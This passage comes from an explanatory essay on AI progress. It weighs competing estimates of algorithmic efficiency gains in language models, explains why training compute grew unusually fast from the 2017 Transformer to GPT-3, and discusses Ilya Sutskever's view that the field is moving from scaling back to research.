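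- Ho and colleagues' estimate measures training efficiency, but Byrnes thinks it mostly reflects the Transformer's growing lead over LSTMs.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity in use falls from 60 to 40 percent, and engineers bring it back to 60. Someone may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, though the company has only kept the efficiency it had before, and the extra chips already count as compute.
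- A study called *Price of Progress* found a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models, not training them. Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Mixture-of-experts models account for a factor of 2 or 3, and five other changes together account for a factor of less than 1.5. Byrnes allows another factor of 2 for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

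These numbers are uncertain too. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, raised his total from 3–5x to 10x after readers objected. Amodei sees unpublished methods that outsiders can't count. But much of the gap between 30 percent and tenfold comes from what each figure includes. Epoch AI counts better data and training after pre-training, while Byrnes counts only the core learning algorithm. Byrnes's figure is therefore more relevant for judging how much the network itself improved.

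### A fast climb from a low base

Even a perfect account of 2017–2020 might be a poor guide to later years, because training compute grew unusually fast in those years. It increased 14,000-fold from the 2017 Transformer to GPT-3, or about 26-fold a year. A forecaster who extended that rate for another six years would have expected a training run of about 10³² FLOP in 2026. Growth of 4.1-fold a year over the same six years would give about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 65,000 times less.

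Training compute for language models could grow so fast because it started far below that of other AI projects. According to a chart in Gwern's essay, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, which had used about 7,000 times as much as that year's Transformer. So the first 7,000-fold of the 14,000-fold increase brought language models up to a level that another project had already reached, and only the last doubling went beyond it. OpenAI could move a large budget to a new use, but that works only once, and bigger runs after that require more chips and more money.

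The sources of improvement have also changed. Mixture-of-experts models altered the network more than any change OpenAI made between GPT-1 and GPT-3. Reinforcement learning added a new stage of training that lets models work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this new stage was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it makes each answer more expensive. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning kept progress going in 2025 despite a shortage of high-quality text. A forecaster who assumed in 2020 that only size would change could therefore have predicted the speed of progress correctly, but partly for the wrong reasons.

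Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, though he was somewhat unsure of the dates. He said companies liked scaling because more data and compute reliably produced a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

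By this dating, the years from the Transformer to GPT-3 belong to the age of research. Researchers found the architecture, the training task and the scaling laws, and companies spent the next five years using them. The period is therefore a weak precedent for scaling an unchanged recipe indefinitely, though people usually cite it as one.

According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), Sutskever soon qualified the remarks, saying that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He thinks the main gap is that models generalize much worse than people and need far more data to learn. His company also has a commercial reason to bet on new ideas, because it has less computing power than its largest rivals. Forethought, writing in September 2026, agrees that current models learn inefficiently but expects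 scaling to continue until AI systems match human AI researchers. It then expects those systems to invent the more efficient learning methods themselves.
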